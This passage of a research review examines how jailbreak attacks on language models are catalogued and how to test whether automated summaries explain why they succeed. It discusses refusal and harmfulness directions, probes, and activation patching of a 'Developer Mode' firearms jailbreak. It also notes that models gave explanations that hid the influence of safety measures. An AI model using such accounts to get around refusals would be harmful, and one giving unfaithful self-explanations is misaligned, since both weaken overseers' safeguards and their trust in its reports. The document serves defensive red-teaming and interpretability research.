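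According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, that month's release brought back a technique for mobile phones that had last appeared nine versions earlier. Old jailbreaks could also return if a new model loses a protection its predecessor had, so developers should keep retired categories and their tests.

### What a growing "other" category means

Maple and colleagues don't consider their tree stable until every attack fits without a catch-all category. That is a good standard for a finished benchmark, but a team that receives new attacks every day needs a catch-all category for those it doesn't understand yet.

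Suppose the share of a team's attacks labelled "other" grows from 4% to 12% in a month. A new technique could explain the increase, but so could a change of attacker model, new labellers who are less sure of the rules, or one odd attack logged hundreds of times. A person should remove the duplicates and read perhaps 30 of the remaining cases. If 20 share a step that no definition covers, the team probably needs a new category. If the cases have nothing in common but fall close to the boundaries between existing categories, the team needs clearer definitions.

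The share of attacks labeled "other" matters more than the count, since a longer search adds attacks to every category. Teams should also look at successful attacks separately, because an attacker that produces a lot of failed nonsense can enlarge "other" without revealing any weakness in the target.

### How MITRE and NIST revise their taxonomies

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its October 2025 release had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and added a maturity level to each technique, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define by the strength of the evidence. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or a realistic demonstration, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack. A jailbreak taxonomy could use a similar field, so that a technique from a single paper doesn't look as well established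 as one that criminals use regularly.

ATLAS now has monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced the change in May in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, along with an easier way for outsiders to propose techniques and a maturity filter. The project behind these changes also helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about language models and AI agents.

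The US standards agency NIST updates its taxonomy more slowly. It published the first edition in January 2024 and the second in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but in early December 2026 its website listed no edition after the second, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The agency uploaded a corrected file for that edition in April 2025 and in June 2025 noted another error to fix in a later revision.

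Contracts and regulations need stable terms, so a slowly updated catalogue suits them, while a red team needs a frequently updated one that names recent attacks. A developer still needs its own taxonomy, because both catalogues cover many kinds of attack on AI systems besides jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues also find that broad frameworks like these, including NIST's and Cisco's, are usually too coarse for sorting individual prompts. The developer can link each of its own detailed categories to the nearest ATLAS or NIST term and note which version it used.

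### New attacks under old labels

Language models now do some of the labelling. Cisco has written a specification for each category, which it calls a "constitution", with hard cases and examples on both sides of the boundary. A model can apply the whole document to every case, and Cisco argues that no human annotator could keep that much detail in mind. Cisco is probably right, and using a model should make the labels more consistent. But a model can also put a new kind of attack in the same wrong category every time.

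The risk of missing a new kind of attack is greatest when the model has to choose from a fixed list. If the list has seven families and no option for "none of these", every attack will get one of the seven names, and the taxonomy will look complete even if attackers invent new techniques. Converting free text into categories can have the same effect. When GPT-5 named techniques without seeing the taxonomy, Giarrusso and colleagues matched its answers to the closest categories so that they could score them. If GPT-5 had described a new technique, this matching would have hidden it.

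A developer can test whether the model detects attacks that fit no existing category by removing a category, say encoding, from its instructions and giving it 50 encoded attacks. If it puts 45 of them in "other", it can at least detect that they don't fit the remaining categories. If it labels most of them role-play or persuasion, then a small "other" category isn't evidence that attackers have stopped inventing techniques. Even a good result somewhat overstates how well the model would detect a truly new technique, because its training already covered encoding.

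The developer should also have a second model describe a sample of attacks without seeing the list of categories, then cluster the descriptions as WildTeaming did. The developer should look more closely at any large cluster spread across several official categories, any category in which a fix stops half the attacks and has no effect on the rest, and any category whose attacks look alike but produce different activity inside the target model.

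People also need to read some of the confidently labelled attacks, because a forced label looks like any other in the records. If 50 encoded attacks are filed under role-play, the developer will have 50 misleading examples for training a role-play classifier and no sign that it needs a classifier for encoded attacks.

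## Testing whether a description is faithful

A label can accurately describe an attack and still mislead readers about why it worked. A labeller can file an attack under "authority" just because the attacker claimed to have authority, but an engineer who reads the label will probably assume that this claim made the attack succeed.

Suppose a company's support bot must not reveal a code word. An automated attacker repeatedly gets the bot to reveal it, and a summariser reads the successful prompts and describes the strategy as "appeals to authority". A reader could take four different claims from that phrase.

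| Claim | What it means here | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The prompts contain authority language | Read them |
| Success | Prompts with authority language get the code word more often | Write new prompts with and without it |
| Dependence | These prompts would fail without their authority language | Remove it and rerun them |
| Reason | The bot reveals the word because it defers to authority | Change the bot, or look inside it |

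A description is faithful only if it names what makes the attack succeed, not just something present in the prompt. The 20-case human check of AutoDAN-Turbo's summaries could test only for presence. In ASTRA, the summariser performs what Liu and colleagues call an "in-depth attribution analysis" of each full success, but this is one model's reading of a prompt and doesn't establish that the success depended on what the summary describes.

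### Sufficiency gain and necessity drop

To test the success claim, a writer who has the description but hasn't seen the attacks writes fresh prompts from it. The same writer also writes control prompts, which have the same goal but don't use the description. The sufficiency gain is the difference between their success rates:

$$\text{sufficiency gain} = S_{\text{fresh}} - S_{\text{control}}$$

To test dependence, an editor removes the feature from copies of the original prompts and leaves the rest alone. The team then runs both versions:

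$$\text{necessity drop} = S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{removed}}$$

In the code-word case, the original prompts also happen to ask the bot to fill in a table. The team gets these results:

| Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Originals | 60% |
| Originals with the authority language removed | 57% |
| Originals with the table layout removed | 12% |
| Fresh prompts written from "appeals to authority" | 9% |
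| Control prompts | 6% |

For authority, the sufficiency gain is 9 − 6 = 3 percentage points and the necessity drop is 60 − 57 = 3 points. For the table layout, the necessity drop is 48 points. The summariser describes the text accurately but misidentifies why the attacks work. If the engineer trained the bot to distrust people who say they are managers, the original attacks would probably still work more than half the time.

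The 48-point drop doesn't show that a table is enough by itself. To find out, the team would have to write "asks the bot to fill in a table" as a new description and measure its sufficiency gain as well. The two measurements can disagree, and the way they disagree is informative:

| | Large necessity drop | Small necessity drop |
|---|---|---|
| **Large sufficiency gain** | The feature drives the attack and works in new prompts | The feature works, but the originals had another way to succeed |
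| **Small sufficiency gain** | The originals need the feature, but the description leaves out something else they need | The description probably covers only what the text looks like |

Small effects take a lot of data to measure. With 100 independent attempts per version, the 95% margin of error on the authority drop is about 14 points, so the true drop could be quite large. The margin on the table drop is about 12 points, which is small compared with the 48-point drop itself. Reducing the authority margin to 3 points would take roughly 2,000 attempts per version, and more if the attempts reuse a handful of prompts.

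### How the numbers can mislead

Edits often change more than one thing. Deleting the authority language also shortens the prompt and may leave a sentence that makes no sense. Deleting the table removes the blank cell, the column headings and the request for a particular format, any of which might matter. To control for this, the editor can replace the feature with neutral text of the same length, and can also make a placebo edit that rewords an unrelated sentence. If the placebo lowers the success rate by 10 points, a 10-point drop from the real edit is little evidence that the feature matters.

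A skilled prompt writer can also distort the sufficiency gain by adding things the description doesn't mention, as the query generator in abstractive red-teaming can. Using the same writer for the controls helps, but only if the description doesn't lead the writer to add other tricks that usually go with it. The team should therefore read the fresh prompts and repeat the test with another writer.

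Repeated sampling causes two problems. One is that the originals were chosen because they succeeded, so their recorded success rate can be too high. Suppose the team records a rate of 100% because each original worked once, but the true rate is 60%. If the copies without authority language succeed 57% of the time, the necessity drop appears to be 43 points when it is really 3. This is a realistic danger, since most of AutoRISE's successful prompts failed when replayed. Rerunning the originals alongside the copies fixes it.

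The other problem is counting a prompt as successful if it works at least once in many attempts. With 15 independent attempts, the success rate rises from 60% to nearly 100% for the original prompts, from 12% to 85% for those without the table, from 9% to 76% for the fresh prompts, and from 6% to 60% for the controls. The table's necessity drop and the authority description's sufficiency gain are then both about 15 points, so the real cause and the wrong description look equally good. Success per attempt is a better measure for testing descriptions.

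Judge errors usually shrink the difference. If the judge catches a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, a true difference $d$ appears as

$$d_{\text{observed}} = (t-f)\,d$$

With $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 10%, the 48-point drop would look like 38 points. This formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both sets of replies, which may not be true. Suppose the bot often fills the blank cell with an invented word and the judge counts any word there as a leak. Removing the table would then remove these false alarms, and the team would record a large necessity drop even though the table never made the bot reveal the real code word. In this example the team can search replies for the exact word, but most harmful requests have no such check.

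Redundant causes can hide an effect. Suppose a different set of attacks asks the bot both to fill in a table and to spell the word one letter per line. Success stays near 60% when the editor removes either feature but falls to 7% when both are gone. Each feature then has a necessity drop close to zero, although together they explain nearly all of the success. To detect this, the team would need to test features in pairs, and ten features make 45 pairs. The opposite happens with a cipher and its key. Removing either one stops the attack, so each gets the full drop. The two drops add up to more than the original success rate, so they can't be read as each feature's share of the success.

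### Generating new failures from a description

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) came close to measuring sufficiency gain, though for image generators. Its system, MultiMon, looks for pairs of sentences that mean different things but get nearly the same representation from CLIP, a model that many image generators use to process prompts. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 read 150 pairs at a time and described general failures, such as ignoring negation. It then wrote 82 new pairs from each description.

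Tong and colleagues found 14 failures. For 12 of these, at least half the new pairs also confused CLIP, and for seven, at least three quarters did. To check that the images were wrong too, they compared 100 of these pairs with 100 from a baseline that went through the same steps but started from random sentences. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which system each pair came from. The generators failed on 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the baseline's.

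On average, Claude's new pairs succeeded about as often as GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5's succeeded less often. The wording of the descriptions also seems to have mattered, because for failures that all three models had identified, new pairs succeeded 83.3% of the time with Claude's descriptions, 80.2% with GPT-4's and 69.5% with GPT-3.5's.

Another of their checks would suit jailbreak summarisers particularly well. When the models had to guess CLIP's failures without seeing any examples, they named only two of the 14, and their descriptions succeeded 29.3% of the time on average, so most of the information came from the examples. A team could likewise ask a jailbreak summariser to guess strategies without reading the log. If it still named "appeals to authority", the team would have reason to suspect that it was repeating a familiar name.

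MultiMon has no necessity test, so its results don't show which part of a description is needed to produce failures. But another model was able to produce new failures from its descriptions, and we have no comparable evidence for most entries in a strategy library.

### Describing differences between collections of text

A team could also sort its prompts into successes and failures and ask a model how the two groups differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a general system for doing this. GPT-3 reads five texts from each group and proposes a difference, such as "is military-related". After it has made 60 proposals from different samples, a second model checks each one on 400 random pairs of texts and keeps those that best separate the groups.

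The system was tested on 54 pairs of collections that already had human-written descriptions. With a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and no checking, one of its top five proposals matched or came close to a human description in only 7% of cases. Adding the checking model raised this to 31%, training GPT-3 for the task raised it to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. Jailbreak summarisers that store their first guess resemble the 7% system because they don't check it either, though current models would presumably guess much better.

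In a follow-up, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, defined the validity of a description $h$ as

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two collections and $T(h,x)$ is how certain people are that $h$ is true of text $x$. They used half the texts to find differences and kept the other half for checking. People checked 21 selected descriptions on the unseen half, and 13 held up after a correction for testing several at once. In the five examples printed in the main text, the checking model's estimate of the difference was between 1.4 and 3 times the human one, so a team that relies only on a model to check may think its descriptions separate the piles better than they do.

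Validity measures only how often a description is true of the text. If authority language appears in every successful prompt and half the failed ones, $V$ is 0.5, even if removing it lowers the attacker's success rate by only 3 points. An attacker that copies its own successes easily produces this pattern, because anything in the first successful prompt spreads to later ones. Zhong and colleagues warn that their system "discovers correlation rather than causation". For example, it found that women mention children or family more often than men when describing happy moments, but this could just mean that women mention people in general more often.

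Later work varies a good deal in how strictly it checks such differences:

- *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts a difference if a model finds the property over 1% more often in one dataset, which is a low bar.
- *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives a model the description and one unseen text, and has it score which of two language models wrote the text. It also corrects for testing many descriptions.
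- *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) adds human checks and estimates how much of the total difference the descriptions capture. A jailbreak team could use such an estimate to see whether a list of correct descriptions still misses most of what separates successes from failures.
- *Dataset Featurization* (2025), whose data include jailbreak prompts, chooses yes-or-no features that make the texts easier for a language model to predict.

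These checks can show that a description fits the prompts. None of them changes a prompt and reruns the target, so dependence remains untested.

### When the words don't match the behaviour

An experiment in *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a prompt's readable text can differ from what the prompt does. The experiment used continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that a developer trains and puts in front of a model's input in place of written instructions. People often try to interpret such a prompt by replacing each part with the word whose representation is nearest.

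Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts to do a task while staying close to a text that had nothing to do with it. In simplified form, they minimised

$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\text{dist}(p, p_d)$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task, $p_d$ is the chosen text, and $\gamma$ sets how much closeness to that text matters. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, five classification tasks and 62 irrelevant texts. The prompts typically reproduced at least 94% of the chosen text and lost less than 2% of their accuracy. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

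Prompts trained to resemble a correct description of the task did no better than those trained to resemble irrelevant texts. Their accuracy fell by 1.6% on average, compared with about 1.5% for the irrelevant texts. A prompt can resemble an irrelevant text and still work because infinitely many lists of numbers have the same nearest words, and some of them work well for the task.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to jailbreak summaries. The model received only the numbers, not the readable text, and the researchers deliberately looked for mismatches. In a written jailbreak, the target model reads the words themselves, so the words must affect it somehow. The experiment is closer to systems like STAR, which search over directions inside a model and then print a description. In both cases, fluent and plausible text is poor evidence of how the numbers affect the model.

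### Can models explain behaviour faithfully?

Summarisers explain another model's behaviour, but most research on faithful explanations is about models explaining their own. In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. They asked 100 times, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality but never gender.

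For each concept in a question, their method estimates the concept's causal effect on the answers and measures how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. They estimate the causal effect by having another model change or remove the concept and then measuring how the answers shift. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across concepts. A jailbreak team could do the same with a library by comparing how often its descriptions mention each feature with that feature's necessity drop. In the code-word case, the descriptions always mention authority and never mention tables, even though tables have the larger necessity drop.

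Matton and colleagues also found that, on a test of social bias, explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of safety measures. This is a little worrying for anyone who asks a target model why it complied with an attack.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. An observer predicts the model's answers with and without the explanation, and the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

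$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the description provides, and it can be negative. Suppose an engineer must predict whether the code-word attacks will still work once the authority language is removed. Without a description, the engineer might guess that they will and be right 57% of the time. Given the description "appeals to authority", the engineer would expect them to fail and be right 43% of the time. The NSG is (0.43 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −33%, so the description would make the engineer's predictions worse.

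Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as patient profiles that differ in one or two details. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. The explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11% to 37%. Randomness in the models' answers explains part of the remaining gap, but not most of it. For Qwen3 32B, the NSG was 35.6%, while an observer that knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached 77.8%.

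Summarisers are outsiders, so the comparison with outside explanations is especially relevant. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 family and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Models' own explanations seem to contain some information that outside explanations lack, but the outside explanations were nearly as useful. This is encouraging for the use of summarisers, although predicting yes-or-no answers about patients is much easier than explaining a jailbreak.

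Despite these averages, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders. NSG also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes questions to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. An attacker can look for the cases where the explanation is wrong, so a good average gives limited reassurance.

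How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and two model judges to predict a model's answers to altered versions of general-knowledge questions. Explanations helped both people and models. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, a smaller gain because the stronger judge could already predict more without help. The results also varied with how the researchers altered the questions. Jailbreak teams should therefore test descriptions on the people who will use them, with the kinds of variation they expect to see.

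### Editing prompts to find the cause

CHIVE, a system from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' *Would this change your answer?* (2026), is probably the most useful template for testing jailbreak descriptions. It samples 30 replies to each of many ordinary prompts and has a model look for odd behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Another model judges whether the results support the agent's explanation.

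In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent changed the parameter names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The names had evidently caused the error, since the arithmetic hadn't changed.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured effects of edits as the answers in their benchmark. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifts the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is at most 15. By this standard, removing authority language from the code-word attacks has no effect, while removing the table shifts the rate by 48 points, just short of the threshold for a change. They also filter out edits that change several things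 at once and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording.

The results suggest that predicting the effect of an edit is easier to teach than explaining a behaviour. Models trained on the experiments got better at predicting how edits would affect their own replies, including on prompts from a new source. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

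### The nearest evidence on jailbreaks

Two searches of the preprint literature found no direct test of whether the summaries written by automated jailbreak systems are faithful. The Paris experiment in abstractive red-teaming tested dependence, but on ordinary questions rather than jailbreaks.

The closest work on jailbreaks is *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined 100 attack templates with 50 harmful requests and tried them on seven models, making 35,000 attempts. They labelled the prompts with 37 readable features, such as the number of steps in the task or a commanding tone. They then used software to learn a causal graph, whose arrows are meant to show which features directly affect the outcome. In this graph, the main direct causes of harmful answers included giving the model a positive character and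 the number of task steps.

Although the graph is based on 35,000 attempts, most of the features describe the template and so vary across only about 100 cases, which makes the evidence weaker. If two features usually occur in the same templates, their effects are hard to separate. The direction of the effects is also unclear. The same five features are the leading direct causes of both harmful answers and answers with warnings, and four of them are also leading causes of refusals. An engineer couldn't tell from the list of causes whether adding steps to a task makes a refusal more or less likely.

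Pan and colleagues checked the graph by shuffling the data so that features no longer matched outcomes. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78, which shows that the graph reflects real patterns in the data. But shuffling breaks both correlations and causal relationships, so the drop doesn't show which of the two the arrows represent. Removing one feature at a time from the templates and rerunning them would test each arrow better.

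Such tests should be affordable. A CHIVE investigation costs about $1–2, so testing all 418 entries in ASTRA's library would cost roughly $400 to $850. Testing jailbreaks would probably require more samples and better judges, but even at ten times the price, the cost would be small compared with that of training a safeguard on the wrong examples.

### Is prediction enough?

One view is that an overseer needs only good predictions. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly. If an engineer can use a description to predict which new prompts will work and what will happen after an edit, it may not matter whether the explanation it gives is true. The engineer can rank attacks, write tests and block prompts without knowing whether the bot "defers" to anyone.

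This view is stronger if the predictions cover edited prompts as well as logged ones. When authority language and tables always appear together in the log, the descriptions "appeals to authority" and "asks for a table" predict success equally well. When someone removes one feature and keeps the other, the wrong description predicts incorrectly. Predicting the effects of edits therefore already requires knowing a good deal about causes.

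Two explanations can predict the same result for every prompt but different results when the target changes. Suppose a company's bot is meant to keep a code word secret, but reveals it in tables and never in ordinary sentences. Its training may have taught it to keep the secret in sentences but not covered tables. Or the bot may never have learned to keep the secret, and an output filter catches the word in sentences but skips table cells. If users see the same refusal message either way, changing the prompt won't show which explanation is right. But if the company removes the filter, ordinary requests will still fail under the first explanation, while under the second anyone who asks for the code word will get it.

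Prediction is therefore probably enough for sorting attacks on a system that stays the same. But the reason an attack works matters when developers change the system, which they do all the time, often in response to attacks they have just found. That reason may also differ from one attack to the next, as Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue from experiments inside models in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Success on other targets doesn't show that a description gives the right reason, since a strategy library can work on them because of its example prompts even if its definitions are wrong. For the support bot, the company could test the reason by turning the filter off in a test copy and asking for the code word in a plain sentence.

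## What evidence from inside the model adds

Turning off the filter tests only explanations that involve the filter. If the support bot's weakness is in the model itself, the company can look at what the model computes while it processes an attack.

### Activations, directions and patches

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that several of the studies below use, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

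Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. The usual way to find one is to run the model on two sets of prompts and subtract the average activations:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token, $A$ might be a set of harmful requests, and $B$ a set of harmless ones. The further a new prompt's activation lies along $r$, the stronger the signal. Researchers can also steer the model by adding $r$ to its activations while it runs.

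This method finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. People or models then label each entry by reading the texts that activate it most.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the model's output. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies those activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. This resembles the necessity test for descriptions, except that the researcher edits the model's internal state instead of the prompt.

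### One direction for refusal

In 2024, the evidence seemed to favour a simple explanation of jailbreaks. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each that controlled refusal, as they reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Erasing this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

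Arditi and colleagues also found that nonsense suffixes interfere with this direction. Together, these results suggest, but don't establish, a global account in which every jailbreak works by weakening the same direction. Erasing the direction shows that a model won't refuse without it, but doesn't show why a particular jailbreak succeeds.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

The global account also equated representing a request as harmful with refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for each. Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model answered it. Activations at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, clustered by whether the model refused.

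Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another way to tell the two directions apart. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". In jailbreaks, they found that the refusal signal was generally weak, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some attacks.

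A summariser can't tell from a prompt whether the story disguises the request or stops the model from refusing a request it still represents as harmful. Both descriptions could fit the same text.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B just before the model began to answer:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
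| Rewrites the request with another model's help | Suppressed | Present |
| Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The rewritten requests triggered the refusal signal and still got harmful answers. This result doesn't fit Chua and colleagues' conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. The researchers tested only one attack of each kind, so other persona attacks might behave differently. They found that both signals became strong again during the answer for the persona and rewriting attacks, and partly returned for the code attack. They argue that this happened too late for the model to change course.

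*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the table. He and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. On Llama 2 7B, the probes classified requests rewritten by the same method as harmful all the way to the final layers. However, they read the activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal for refusal, not harmfulness. When He and colleagues translated two of their probes' directions into the nearest words, they got "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. What they call harmfulness may be what Chua and colleagues call refusal, in which case the two studies agree.

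Their third probe was slightly more accurate than the other two on that model but harder to interpret. The words nearest its "safe" end were "Yes", "TL", "erem", "ferrer" and "lemagne".

### Different attacks work differently

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested the global account more broadly. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Their dataset contains 10,800 attempts, presumably because it also includes the 300 unmodified requests. They ran the attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes to predict from the model's activations on the prompt whether each attempt would succeed.

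The probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model, and over 80% on three, when tested on jailbreak methods included in their training data. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and accuracy was often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with no specific safety training, on which the probes did consistently better.

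This is good evidence against a simple shared signal, but it doesn't rule one out. A new attack might shift all the activations at once, which would leave a probe's decision boundary in the wrong place even though the same feature matters. Kirch and colleagues note that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

Multi-turn attacks also differ from each other. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) compared three automated systems that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. The directions that separated harmful from harmless conversations were only weakly to moderately similar across the three systems.

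The harmfulness signal also became clearer as the conversations went on. This suggests that gradual escalation doesn't work by hiding the harm from the model, although a reader might reasonably explain it that way. But the later messages may simply have been more explicit, and Husieva and Alvarez don't claim to have found why the attacks succeeded.

These findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues. A single direction may control refusal even if different attacks affect it in different ways, or get an answer despite it. The explanation "it weakens the refusal signal" would then be true of many jailbreaks but would not help an overseer much in telling them apart.

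### How LOCA explains a single jailbreak

LOCA, the method used in Kumar and Ahuja's experiments, explains one jailbreak at a time. It starts with a harmful request that the target refused and a jailbreak version of the same request that worked. It then looks for the smallest set of changes to the jailbreak's activations that makes the target refuse again.

The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA has to match their tokens. If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 40, LOCA uses each of the 10 four times. The formatting tokens after the request are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches them one to one.

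Each patch changes one concept at one token. If $h_j$ is the jailbreak's activation, $h_o$ the matching activation from the refused request, and $v$ a direction of length 1 from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the patched activation is

$$\tilde h_j = h_j + v\,v^{\top}(h_o - h_j)$$

The patch gives the concept the strength it had in the refused request and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

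Trying every combination of token and concept would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each one:

$$d(i,v) = \big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}}\text{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)^{\top}v\big]\,\big[(h_o-h_{j,i})^{\top}v\big]$$

KL divergence measures how much the target's predictions for the first token of its reply differ between the two prompts. The first bracket is how quickly that difference changes as the concept grows stronger at token $i$, and the second is how far the patch would move the concept. LOCA applies the patch with the most negative estimate, recalculates all the estimates, and chooses again.

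Recalculating matters because one patch can change what the next should be. Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods, including one from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Both choose all their patches at once and average part of the calculation over tokens. The earlier methods often failed to restore refusal after 20 patches, while LOCA needed about six on average on Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is a little unfair, since neither method was designed to explain individual jailbreaks and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them. But LOCA also did worse on Gemma 2 when they removed the recalculation or averaged over tokens, so recalculating and treating tokens separately both seem to help.

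| Target | Where LOCA generally restored refusal | Average patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | By layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | From layer 36 | 9 |

In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, these layers are more than halfway through the model. Much of the processing has already happened by that point, so a patch there may restore refusal without revealing much about how the prompt stopped the model from refusing.

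Kumar and Ahuja also matched the tokens of the two requests at random, which worked about as well. They suspect that most tokens in the refused request carry a similar safety signal, so it hardly matters which one LOCA copies from. If so, a patch shows where in the jailbreak that signal is missing, but not which words in the refused request correspond to which words in the jailbreak.

### The "Developer Mode" case

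Kumar and Ahuja work through one example in detail, an attack that tells Llama to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to acquire firearms illegally. They applied LOCA separately at layers 11 and 3. The last column shows how much the target's first-token predictions still differed from those for the refused request.

| Layer | Token patched | Change in concept | What the concept seems to respond to | KL after patch |
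|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant", in the formatting before the reply | +1.50 | The same token after harmful requests | 0.77 |
| 11 | A closing bracket and full stop | −1.48 | Requests to generate code | 0.04 |
| 3 | "fabric", from "fabricating" | −0.79 | Generic text, with no clear pattern | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant", in the formatting before the reply | −0.39 | Newsletters, website cookies and logins | 2.71 |
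| 3 | A closing bracket and full stop | −0.87 | Full stops in text about chemical companies | 0.99 |
| 3 | A full stop | −1.20 | Full stops in text about chemical companies | 0.77 |
| 3 | The marker that ends the user's turn | +0.70 | The same marker after harmless questions | 0.40 |

Two patches at layer 11 were enough. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack suppressed a signal associated with harmful requests and made the prompt resemble a harmless request for code.

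Layer 3 is much harder to interpret. The last patch strengthened a concept that responds to harmless questions, and this made the target refuse, the opposite of what one would expect from the concept's label. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that they probably misinterpreted the concept.

In the same layer, they take the "fabricating" patch as evidence that the model treated inventing information as harmless. But they also note that this concept has no clear pattern, so they seem to have based the interpretation mostly on the word in the prompt, a mistake summarisers also make.

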